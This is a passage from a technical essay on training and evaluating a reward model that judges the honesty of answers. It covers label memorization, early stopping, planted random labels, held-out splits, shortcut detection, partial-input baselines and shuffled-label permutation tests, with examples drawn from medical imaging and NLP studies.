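A companion piece, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, adds a control. Training Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on 5,000 coding examples for three epochs produced the steps, but training it on 15,000 different examples for one epoch did not. It also warns that a learning rate that declines steadily to zero can smooth out the steps, so a curve without them does not rule out memorization.

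The first epoch is unusually informative for the honesty scorer because the model hasn't seen the pairs before. If the loss averaged 0.60 near the end of that epoch and 0.45 just after the second began, most of the difference would come from the model having already seen the pairs. This comparison fails if the data contain near-duplicates, because the model will then see close copies of some pairs within the first epoch.

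In one of Howard and Whitaker's runs, the loss on held-out questions jumped in the third epoch while accuracy on them kept improving. Loss and accuracy can both rise because memorization makes a model overconfident. Suppose a model's accuracy on two-way choices rises from 70% to 72% while the probability it gives its preferred answer rises from 0.70 to 0.95. Its loss goes up from 0.611 to 0.876 because each mistake now has a much higher loss.

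Howard and Whitaker consider this harmless if only accuracy matters. But the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues later trained showed the same drops and lost accuracy on unseen pairs. Overconfidence also matters more in a reward model, because the training that follows often uses the size of its scores and not just their order.

### Which labels a model learns first

If models learned the concept before they memorized anything, a team could stop training in between. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found early evidence for this order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained a network for one epoch 100 times, each from a different starting point. With real data, the network tended to classify the same examples correctly every time, which suggests that it had learned patterns those examples shared. With random data, the examples differed much less in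 difficulty.

Baygorrea and Gomes followed the process epoch by epoch. They trained each network for 200 epochs in batches of 256 images and tested it on images with correct labels. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Wrong labels | Training accuracy at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (epoch) | Epoch when half the wrong labels were fitted | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
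| 20% | 79.0% | 97.3% (5.6) | 18.2 | 99.2% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 59.1% | 96.5% (4.9) | 20.1 | 98.7% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 39.3% | 94.8% (4.1) | 20.9 | 97.9% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 86.3% (3.1) | 23.2 | 96.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, training accuracy almost exactly matched the share of correct labels, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach without memorizing. The networks gave the true digit for 83% to 96% of the mislabelled images and the recorded wrong digit for at most 3%. Over the following epochs, training accuracy rose above that share and test accuracy fell. In the honesty data, the corresponding sign would be training accuracy that pauses near 75% and then climbs to 98%.

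Those wrong labels were artificial, but Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, report the same sequence for mistakes made by human annotators on CIFAR-10 images. They measured how many different directions individual examples pull the last layer's weights in. When this number peaked, about 94 of the 100 examples that contributed most to it were mislabelled. The number rose while the networks memorized wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them, so a low value late in training does not show that a model has memorized little.

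*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (May 2026) reports the opposite order, with networks fitting the wrong labels faster than the correct ones in the first epochs. The networks learned addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12. The paper attributes the result to full-batch training, where every update uses the entire data set. Every update then includes all the wrong labels, and when they are few, each influences the weights more than a correct label does. With small batches, each update contains different wrong labels, and the effect weakens or disappears.

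The paper also reports the reversal on MNIST, but the evidence is weak. After one epoch of full-batch training with 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that had memorized nothing would match about as many. If it gives the true digit 2.86% of the time, its other guesses are spread over nine wrong digits, so about one in nine of them, or 10.8% of all guesses, will match a randomly chosen wrong label. By the second epoch, the network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones. The arithmetic result is harder to explain by chance, since a random match among 113 possible answers happens less than 1% of the time.

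The language models that Du and colleagues trained on ordinary addition produced the true sums first, so arithmetic itself doesn't cause the reversal. The batch size is a more likely cause. A reward model that processes 64 pairs per step should therefore learn the concept first, if it can learn it at all. But memorization may soon follow, given that Howard and Whitaker's model stored many questions after one exposure.

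### When to stop training

Stopping training early can prevent a large loss of accuracy, but the training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules by how many percentage points of test accuracy each lost relative to the best epoch.

| Stopping rule | 20% wrong labels | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 12.0 | 30.8 | 66.3 |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 65.1 |
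| Stop at the best accuracy on 500 held-out noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Stop when predictions on the training data change least (Label Wave) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Stopping when the training loss leveled off was about as bad as never stopping, because the loss levels off only after the model has memorized most of the wrong labels. Using even 500 held-out labels with the same noise rate to decide when to stop worked far better. The Label Wave rule, which needs no extra labels, counts how many training examples change their predicted label from one epoch to the next. It stops training at the first minimum, before memorization makes the count rise again. A reward model trained for only two or three epochs would need this count every few dozen steps instead of once per epoch.

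These were small networks learning digits, and the mistakes in the table were random. Early stopping helps much less with systematic mistakes. In another set of runs, Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40% of the images as the next digit up, so that some 3s became 4s. After one epoch, the networks predicted the next digit for 21% of the mislabelled images. The rate would have been 19% if their predictions had not depended on which images were mislabelled, so they had learned the mistake as a rule and memorized hardly anything. A reward model could learn its judges' preference for long answers just as early. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy on the rare cases that, in Feldman's account, a good learner has to memorize.

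### Grokking, or judging too early

A team can also abandon a model too soon. In grokking, a model first fits its training data perfectly but does badly on held-out examples, and its held-out accuracy rises only much later.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* shows that networks can grok, or generalize long after fitting their training data, even when some labels are wrong. The networks trained for 200,000 epochs on half of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. They quickly reached 100% training accuracy, wrong labels included, but their accuracy on unseen sums improved substantially only later. With the simplest optimizer, that accuracy was still low when training ended, though it was rising. Networks grokked sooner when fewer labels were wrong. Stronger weight decay also made them grok sooner with two of the three other optimizers.

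The paper also found that a model can contain a rule that doesn't show in its answers. Networks that learn this kind of addition represent numbers as waves, so the researchers kept only the strongest wave in each unit. After this filtering, networks trained with 80% wrong labels answered unseen sums almost perfectly. In a transformer, a similar filter raised accuracy on unseen sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. The filter works because the researchers already knew what form the rule would take, and nobody has a comparable description of honesty to filter for.

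Grokking is a weak reason to keep training the honesty scorer. The networks that showed it needed very many passes over data that follow an exact rule, whereas reward models usually train for a few epochs on judgements that don't follow one. Poor held-out accuracy after three epochs shows that the scorer has not learned the concept so far. More training on the same pairs might still teach it, but that is uncertain and would need its own held-out results to justify it.

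### Planting random labels during a run

The most direct way to watch memorization is to plant examples whose labels nobody could predict. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, set out a procedure:

1. Take fresh unlabelled examples from the same source as the training data. In most of their experiments, they used a fifth as many as there were labelled ones.
2. Give each a label at random, mix them in with the real data, and train as usual.
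3. Record the error on the planted examples separately throughout the run.

In a two-way choice, a model that has memorized none of the planted labels gets half of them wrong. If a model's error on them is E, then 1 − 2E estimates the share it has memorized. An honesty scorer that got 10% of its planted pairs wrong would have memorized about 80% of them.

Garg and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the same number. With high probability,

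error on new examples ≤ error on the real training labels + (1 − 2E) + a sampling term

If a model trains on 10,000 real pairs and 2,000 planted ones, with errors of 5% and 45% respectively, the first two terms add up to 15%. The sampling term adds about 12 points at 90% confidence, so the model should be right on at least 73% of new pairs. In an experiment with BERT on film reviews, the method predicted 79.8% accuracy, and the actual accuracy was 88.04%.

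The guarantee becomes useless once the model fits the planted labels, because 1 − 2E then approaches 100%. For deep networks, it also depends on the assumption that a model fits the planted wrong labels at least as well as it would fit unseen ones. For the honesty data, it would only cover agreement with new labels from the same judges, so a scorer that had learned their preference for length could pass. Planting random labels also reduced accuracy in a network trained until it fitted all its training data, though it had little effect when the researchers stopped training early.

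Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, track memorization without altering the main training run. After each epoch, they copy the model, train the copy for one step on a small batch with random labels, and record how far its loss on that batch falls. They average these drops over the run so far. They expect a model that has been memorizing to fit new random labels more easily. In one comparison, a network trained on clean labels needed 99 steps to adopt a single wrong label, while a network trained with half its labels randomized needed two. Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, the measure correlated at 0.884 with accuracy on the wrong labels. It ranks models by their tendency to memorize but does not count the examples they have memorized.

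Another option is to give every training example a second, random label and train a small output layer, or head, to predict it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) trains only the head on the random labels, so the main model trains exactly as it would have without them. On ImageNet, the head eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, using features from a network trained only on the true labels. The head's accuracy began to rise slightly before the network's training and test accuracy diverged.

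A head could do the memorizing itself. To check, Becker and colleagues froze the network at different stages of training and trained a new head on each frozen copy. The head failed on an untrained network, so the information it used on the trained copies must have come from training. The number of possible random labels sets the size of a simple head, and a head that is too small fails to detect memorization. The team used 10,000 labels for a data set of 50,000 images and 100,000 for ImageNet.

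The head measures how easily the model's features identify individual examples, which is not quite memorization as defined here. Across individual images, its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.08 with the score that compares runs with and without an example. A language model's features may distinguish one text from another before any fine-tuning, so a team using a head on the honesty scorer should first train one on the original language model and count only the increase in accuracy. Planted pairs avoid this problem because the scorer has to reproduce their random labels in its own output, as it does with the judges' random mistakes.

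## Building a held-out test

The company needs a held-out set to measure how well the honesty scorer judges pairs it has never seen, because planted pairs can only show how many labels it has memorized. The result depends heavily on which pairs the company holds out.

### What to hold out together

A held-out test can be a random 10% of the examples if the examples are unrelated. But many data sets contain several records from each person, and a random draw then puts some of a person's records in the training data and others in the test.

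*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records. A model tested on randomly drawn records can reach 100% accuracy, because it has trained on other records of the same four people and can identify each one by speed. On people missing from its training data, it is right about half the time.

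Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, measured the effect in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They cut recordings from 33 patients with major depression and 30 healthy people into 8,267 two-second segments, then trained a simple classifier to tell patients from healthy people. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient's segment a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person's. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

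Splitting the segments at random gave an AUC of 0.9996. Splitting them by person, so that nobody appeared in both the training and test sets, gave 0.939. The model ranked about one pair in 16 wrongly with the split by person, compared with one in 2,500 with the random split.

They then trained another classifier to recognise whose brain a segment came from, without giving it any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of each person it named. This recovered the diagnoses perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 per person. Recognising people is therefore enough to explain the near-perfect result, although the 0.939 suggests that the recordings also contain some real sign of depression. The random split also made the result look more precise than it was. Over ten repeats, its AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.045 for the split by person.

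The right data to hold out depends on what will be new when people use the model. Saeb and colleagues recommend holding out whole people if the model will diagnose new patients, later records if it will follow patients in its training data, and whole clinics if it will be used at a new clinic.

The honesty scorer will face new prompts, so all pairs that share a prompt should go on the same side. Suppose a judge ranked four answers to one prompt, which gives six pairs. A scorer that has trained on "A beats B" and "B beats C" can get "A beats C" right without any notion of honesty, because it has already stored a high score for A and a low one for C. The company may also want to know whether the scorer agrees with judges whose labels it never saw, or copes with answers from a newer language model. For those questions it should hold out judges, or the most recent pairs. (It should also shuffle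 labels by the same unit if it runs a shuffled-label test.)

Holding out both prompts and judges uses up data quickly. If the company holds out a fifth of each, and each judge worked across all the prompts, 64% of the pairs remain for training and 4%, or 400 pairs, for testing. The other 32% combine a held-out prompt with a training judge, or a training prompt with a held-out judge, so they belong in neither set.

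Splitting by the wrong unit used to be common. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted medical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and 28 of them had split by record. The median error was 5.6% in papers that split by record and 13% in those that split by person. These papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole gap. But the team also compared the two methods on a single data set, using a phone's motion sensor data to predict whether its owner was sitting, walking or climbing stairs. With data from two people, the error was 2% when they split by record and 27% when they split by person.

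### Does splitting by person make models look too bad?

Max Little, who reviewed that paper before publication, thought its advice could do harm. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents his objection alongside replies from the other reviewer and the original paper's authors.

Little argues that each person's records often cluster around values unlike anyone else's, so removing a person from the training data also removes part of the pattern the model needed to learn. The model then underfits, missing patterns it could have learned from fuller data, and the test exaggerates its error. With few people, the estimate also varies a lot from one split to the next. Splitting by person also doesn't remove other confounds. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can pass the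 test by detecting age.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, accepted that models may underfit but argued that the intended use should determine the split. The paper's reply was that with a random split and a small group of people, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of their noses.

Little is right that a test with few people can understate what a larger study would achieve. When the phone data were split by person, the error fell from 27% to 7% as the model trained on more people. When they were split by record, the error stayed near 2% throughout, so it did not reveal that two people were too few. The mismatch Little describes between training people and test people would also arise with every new patient. In a simulation where Saeb and colleagues could generate new people at will, the split by person came closer to the true error. Little fairly calls that simulation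 a toy built to show the effect, but he does not show that a random split better predicts results on new people.

He suggests running both splits and treating an unexpected gap as a sign that the model is recognising individuals. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, calls running both the current best practice, since one overestimates performance and the other underestimates it. For the honesty scorer, averaging the two scores would be wrong, because the split by prompt estimates performance on new prompts, while the random split is useful only for diagnosis.

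### Near-duplicates and repeated use

A split by prompt fails if the same question appears twice in slightly different words. Overlapping images cause an equivalent problem. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, cut microscope images of tumours into overlapping tiles, so neighbouring tiles share some of their pixels. A random split of such tiles would test a model partly on pixels that were also in its training data.

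For text, a team can list every run of five consecutive words in each prompt and answer, and link any two items that share more than, say, half of their runs. Each group of linked items goes on one side of the split. Paraphrases share few word runs, so someone should also read the closest remaining matches. Even a modest number of near-copies raises the test score. A scorer that is right on 65% of new pairs and 98% of near-copies will score 68.3% on a test set with 10% near-copies. Preprocessing that uses the whole data set before the split can also leak information.

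A test set also becomes less reliable as a team uses it to make choices. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of the scorer, all of them right on 70% of new pairs, and keeps the one that does best on 400 held-out pairs. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the winner will score about 74% on average through luck alone. Versions of one model share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but the winner's score will still tend to be too high. The company therefore needs one set for training, another for choices such as when to stop, and a final one that it uses only once.

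Dargam, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *S2 Heart Sound Detects Aortic Valve Calcification Independent of Hemodynamic Changes in Mice*, show how much the choice of test set can change the measured accuracy. They classified the heart sounds of 24 mice as healthy, kidney disease, or kidney disease with a calcified heart valve. They correctly split the data by mouse, with five mice in the test set, and tried all 2,400 ways to choose those five. Averaged over all the splits, accuracy for the three classes was 78%, 40% and 48%. They then presented the split with the lowest error as their final algorithm, with accuracies of 97%, 90% and 85%.

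The paper reports both sets of figures, and its stated reason for choosing the split was to ensure that the training mice represented the disease well. But the abstract gives only the results from the best split. The averages are a better forecast of results on a new mouse, because a new mouse is like one drawn at random. 40% is not much above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes.

### How many pairs, and how good the labels

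If a model is right on a share p of n independent test pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model scores 75% on 400 held-out pairs, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, so 1,600 pairs would bring it down to 2.1 points.

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, because a scorer that misinterprets the prompt may get all of them wrong. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation r between their results, n pairs are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent pairs. If the 400 pairs come from 100 prompts and r is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 211 independent pairs, and the margin grows to 5.8 points.

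Wrong labels in the test set cause a different problem. Suppose a model picks the truly more honest answer with probability a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random. The model agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so its measured score is

s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

At e = 0.25, a perfect scorer gets 75%, a scorer that is right 90% of the time gets 70%, and guessing still gets 50%. Noise squeezes the whole range from 50% to 100% into half the space. To recover the true accuracy, solve for a:

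a = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

This calculation also widens the margin of error. A score of 70% on 400 noisy pairs has a margin of 4.5 points, which becomes 9 points on the corrected accuracy of 90%. Uncertainty about the noise rate e adds to the error. If e could be anywhere from 21% to 30%, as in the earlier estimate from 400 doubly labelled pairs, the same 70% could mean a true accuracy from 84% to 100%.

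If every label were correct, 43 pairs would be enough for a margin of 9 points at 90% accuracy. So at this noise rate, careful relabelling gives more information for the money unless it costs more than nine times as much per pair. At e = 0.05, the correction widens the margin by only a ninth, so there is much less reason to relabel if the mistakes are random.

Shared mistakes are a stronger reason to relabel, because the formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the judges'. Take the earlier case in which long, confident falsehoods fooled every judge on 20% of pairs, and random slips affected another 5%. A perfect honesty scorer agrees with 75% of these labels. A scorer that prefers the same falsehoods but is otherwise right agrees with 95%, even on new pairs whose labels it cannot have memorized, although its true accuracy is only 80%. A held-out score well above 1 − e therefore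 points to either leakage or a mistake that the scorer shares with its judges. The company can notice this only if its estimate of e includes shared mistakes, which cannot be detected from disagreement between judges.

A few hundred clean pairs would solve both problems. The company should draw them at random from the final test set and have people check the claims against sources instead of going by impression, without seeing the original labels or the scorer's choices. It should count separately any pair they cannot settle. They should check every pair in the sample, because rechecking only those where the scorer and the label disagree misses the cases where both are wrong and so overstates the scorer's accuracy. At e = 0.25, a scorer with a true accuracy of 70% would then appear to reach 77.5%.

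### What a good score leaves open

A scorer that has only memorized its training labels has to guess on new pairs. With 400 held-out pairs, guessing is very unlikely to score above about 55%, so a higher score rules out pure memorization, provided that no information about the held-out labels leaked into training.

The scorer may still rely on a shortcut. Suppose that in 80% of clean pairs the more honest answer is also the longer one. Each of the three scorers below is right on 80% of 400 clean held-out pairs.

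| Scorer | 320 pairs where the honest answer is longer | 80 pairs where it is shorter | All 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes only by length | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Judges honesty, with some errors | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mostly length, some honesty | 95% | 20% | 80% |

The third column is a conflict test, which can distinguish scorers that the overall score cannot. But with only 80 pairs, its margin of error is up to 11 percentage points. The company would have to carefully label 2,000 randomly sampled pairs to find 400 conflict pairs, so it will probably want to write some of them.

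One way to write the test pairs is to shorten a true answer without removing anything that matters, then pair it with a long false one. The original judges' labels are no use here, because if length fooled the judges, they got pairs like these wrong.

Conflict pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to length. Many careful readers would struggle to choose between a short "I don't know" and a detailed fabrication. As a control, the company can pad one answer with harmless words and see whether its score rises. If the scorer measures honesty, the padding should barely change the score. *RoentMod* (2025) does something similar with real chest X-rays, using an image generator to add or remove one finding while keeping the rest of the image fixed.

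Existing data sometimes contain the cases a held-out test needs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so a drain on an X-ray usually means that someone has already diagnosed the condition. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a collapsed-lung classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without, so it was worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

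A conflict test covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of. A scorer that isn't affected by length might still reward a confident tone, and testing for that would require separate pairs.

### Testing in a new place

A team can catch some shortcuts it did not anticipate by testing the model on data from a new source, where the accidental patterns in the training data may not hold.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two of the systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new patients from all three. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training systems and 0.815 on patients from the third, in Indiana. The Indiana data included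 only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true value there could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

Radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861, so most of the network's 0.931 could be reached without looking at the lungs. Within each hospital system, where that rule is useless, the network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. Another network could identify the hospital system from the X-ray over 99.9% of the time.

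Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by building training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospital systems. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test patients from those two systems. When one system had about ten times the other's rate, the network scored higher on test patients from the two systems, but not in Indiana.

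Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) report a more extreme case in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They compared two networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. One was trained on COVIDx, a public collection, and the other on a private collection in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same Henry Ford hospitals over the same months. The table gives their AUCs.

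| Training data | Its own test set | Wisconsin hospitals | Hospitals in Valencia, Spain | MIDRC, from several institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The COVIDx network looks perfect on the usual held-out test, where the other network looks mediocre, but it does little better than guessing on any other test.

To find out what the model might have learned, the team trained networks they called "shortcut detectives". They randomly split 46,894 X-rays with no signs of disease into two halves and changed the sharpness or contrast of one half. A detective trained to tell the halves apart could only learn about sharpness or contrast. Before using the detectives, the team checked them on the Henry Ford X-rays, where their AUC was close to 0.5. The AUC rose to 1.00 when the team added the artificial change to the positive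 X-rays, and fell to 0.00 when they added it to the negative ones instead.

On COVIDx, the detectives separated positive from negative patients with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, although they had never trained on a COVID-19 case. On the three outside collections, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. This shows that COVIDx contained the shortcut. The COVIDx network probably learned it or something similar, because its performance collapsed at other hospitals.

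Cleaning the images does not reliably stop networks from using shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks could still exploit the source of the X-rays after the images were cropped to the lungs and several obvious differences between sources were removed. The paper also suggests that sicker patients may lie down for their X-rays while others stand. If so, some shortcuts would be present at every hospital, and testing at a new one would not reveal them.

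Changing the type of network doesn't seem to help much either. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites work by Rafferty and Rajan, who tested networks across four large X-ray collections and found no design that was consistently robust. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, found that the strength of shortcuts depended on the institution and the patients, but that patterns were broadly similar across several types of model. Testing for shortcuts is still not routine. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* tested a COVID-19 model at one outside hospital but acknowledges that it did not check which parts of the image the model relied on.

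Kheiri and colleagues tested whether a network relied on which medical centre a slide came from. They trained it to distinguish two types of lung cancer without any slides from one centre, then tested it on that centre's slides. It misclassified 48 of 256 slide images of one type. They then added the centre's images of the other type to the training data. Errors on the first type rose to 198 of 256, which suggests that the network had learned to associate the centre's appearance with the other cancer. The addition also made the other label more common in training, which could account for part of the rise. The average effect over repeated runs was in the same direction for three network designs, though its size varied widely.

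The honesty scorer could be tested on prompts from a different product, with answers from a different language model and labels from different judges. If it does worse on this test, the company still has to find out why, since the new examples may be harder.

### Models that see half the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of the input, which should not be enough to answer. If the model does well anyway, the data contain a shortcut.

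The best-known example comes from language inference, the task on which the 100 copies of BERT behaved so differently. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer depends on both sentences, yet *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that on six of ten data sets, models given only the hypothesis did clearly better than always choosing the most common label. The paper's analysis suggests that they used differences in word choice and grammar between the classes.

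*Adversarial NLI* (2019) measures this for a stronger model. On SNLI, a standard data set with three roughly equal classes, the model was right 92.6% of the time when given both the premise and the hypothesis, and about 71% with only the hypothesis. The paper also introduced a harder test, for which people wrote examples to fool existing models over three rounds. On the second round, the full model scored 48.9% and the hypothesis-only model 46.3%. Seeing the premise added less than three points, so much of the model's apparent understanding of inference on SNLI did not carry over to the harder examples.

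A high baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but the full model may not use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses a proposal by Srikanth and Rudinger to test whether it does by altering the input. If the model's answer stays the same when you replace the premise with one that changes the correct answer, the model is probably ignoring the premise.

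A low baseline score doesn't prove that the data is clean either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) constructs an extreme case by copying every example three times, giving each copy a different label, and replacing the premise with that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this data, but a model that sees both parts can copy the answer from the premise. A premise-only baseline would reveal the problem, but some shortcuts require both parts. The BERT copies that failed the conflict cases may have relied on words shared by the two sentences, which a model can't detect from one sentence alone.

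Later work has extended the method to questions about images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's test questions and testing it on the rest. This training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on one visual reasoning benchmark and 13.1 on another. Removing the most predictable questions from one of them lowered a fine-tuned model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without images and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them, so the benefit of seeing the images grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. On a third benchmark, the text-only model learned little from the questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the images. The paper attributes this to knowledge from pretraining, so a model can score well on partial input even when the test set has no flaw specific to it.

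Researchers also use such baselines to improve training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) first trains a hypothesis-only model, then uses it to make the main model rely less on cues in the hypothesis alone.

The partial input can be metadata instead of text. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* describes an attempt to predict heart attacks from the recording machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. The rule that ranked pneumonia patients by hospital was the same kind of baseline.

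The company can build several baselines for its honesty data in an afternoon. One would use only the lengths of the two answers, another only which language model wrote each answer, and a third the answers without the prompt. If the longer answer is the more honest one in 80% of pairs and a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the length baseline will score 65% on ordinary held-out labels. An 8-billion-parameter scorer that also gets 65% may have learned only to compare lengths. The baseline without prompts is harder to interpret, because a reader can often spot a false statement without knowing what question it answered.

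## Retraining on shuffled labels

The company can interpret the honesty scorer's held-out accuracy only if it knows what accuracy a scorer would get with nothing to learn. In theory that is 50%, but a mistake in the split, the choice of settings or the scoring code can raise it unnoticed. To measure it directly with a shuffled-label test, the company shuffles the labels among the answers, repeats its whole procedure, and records the score.

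### How to run the test

1. Shuffle the labels of the whole data set before doing anything else with it.
2. Rerun every step that produced the real result, including the split, any filtering, the choice of settings, the training and the rule for when to stop.
3. Score the resulting model on the held-out examples, using their shuffled labels as the right answers.
4. Repeat with a new shuffle each time until you have B scores. Their spread is the null distribution.
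5. Count the shuffled runs that did at least as well as the real one. If there are b of them, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

For preference pairs, the company can flip a coin once for each prompt instead of shuffling labels. If the coin lands heads, the company swaps the winner and loser in all of that prompt's pairs.

If the labels carry no information, the real labelling is just another arbitrary arrangement, so after B shuffles its score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 19 shuffles, it ranks first by chance one time in 20. Reaching p = 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 shuffles, and reaching p = 0.01 takes at least 99.

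Many programs compute b/B instead, which Phipson and Smyth (2010) criticise in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, b/B flags a result whenever b is 0 or 1. Those are 2 of the 21 equally likely values of b, so the false alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. The error matters most when researchers run many tests. If they test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none matters. Standard corrections for multiple tests can't remove these false alarms, because multiplying a p-value of zero leaves it at zero.

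*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) applied the test to two models meant to detect depression. The first used wrist activity data from 55 people and had an AUC of 0.928. None of 201 shuffled runs matched it, so p = 1/202 ≈ 0.005. The second used smartphone data from 38 students and had an AUC of 0.636. Nine of 57 shuffled runs did at least as well, so p = 10/58 ≈ 0.17. This second result is no evidence of a real relationship, but it doesn't rule one out. Only seven of the students counted as depressed, and the model identified one of them.

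### Where the null distribution sits

The p-value shows whether the real score stands out from the shuffled ones. A team should also check whether the shuffled scores average close to chance. If they don't, the model is getting information about the test labels from something other than the concept, and the real score is probably inflated in the same way.

This second check can take very few runs. On 400 independent test pairs, a guesser's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. One shuffled run at 58% is 3.2 standard deviations above 50%, which happens by chance less than one time in 1,000. If the 400 pairs share prompts and are equivalent to only 211 independent ones, as in the earlier example, a score that high happens by chance about one time in 100. Either way, the company should run another shuffle and, if that also scores high, look for the leak before trusting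 any real score.

This shortcut doesn't work with small test sets. On the data from 38 students, one of Alve's shuffled runs reached an AUC of 0.908, although the average over all 57 runs was 0.482. The team also has to account for base rates, because chance accuracy is above 50% when one label is more common.

For the honesty scorer, the position of the null distribution matters more than the p-value. A held-out accuracy of 70% on 400 independent pairs is eight standard deviations above guessing, so ruling out luck doesn't require retraining an 8-billion-parameter model 19 times. Two or three shuffled runs would be a reasonable check on the pipeline. In a medical study with 40 patients, luck is a serious possibility, and the p-value is worth the computing time.

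If the company also records training accuracy on the shuffled runs, as Zhang and colleagues did in their random-label experiments, it can better judge whether memorization explains the scorer's accuracy on the real labels. If the scorer reaches 97% on shuffled labels in the usual number of epochs, then 98% on the real labels is no evidence that it learned anything. If it reaches only 60%, it memorized about a fifth of the shuffled labels. Memorization would then be a poor explanation for how the real scorer matched at least 92% of the wrong labels, and a shared mistake among the judges would be a likelier one. The comparison is rough, because 10,000 arbitrary labels may take longer to memorize than 2,500 exceptions to a rule.

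### Why the shuffle has to come first

Labels can affect a result before training begins. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation of a mistake that was common in research on gene activity. Each simulated data set had 20 samples, each with 6,000 random numbers representing the activity of 6,000 genes. The researchers labeled ten samples class 1 and the other ten class 2. There was no real difference between the classes, so an unbiased test should show about 10 errors in 20.

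They tested their classifiers in three ways. Two used leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a classifier on each sample in turn after training it on the other 19.

| How the researchers tested the classifier | Errors out of 20 |
|---|---|
| On the same 20 samples it trained on | None in 98.2% of data sets, and never more than one |
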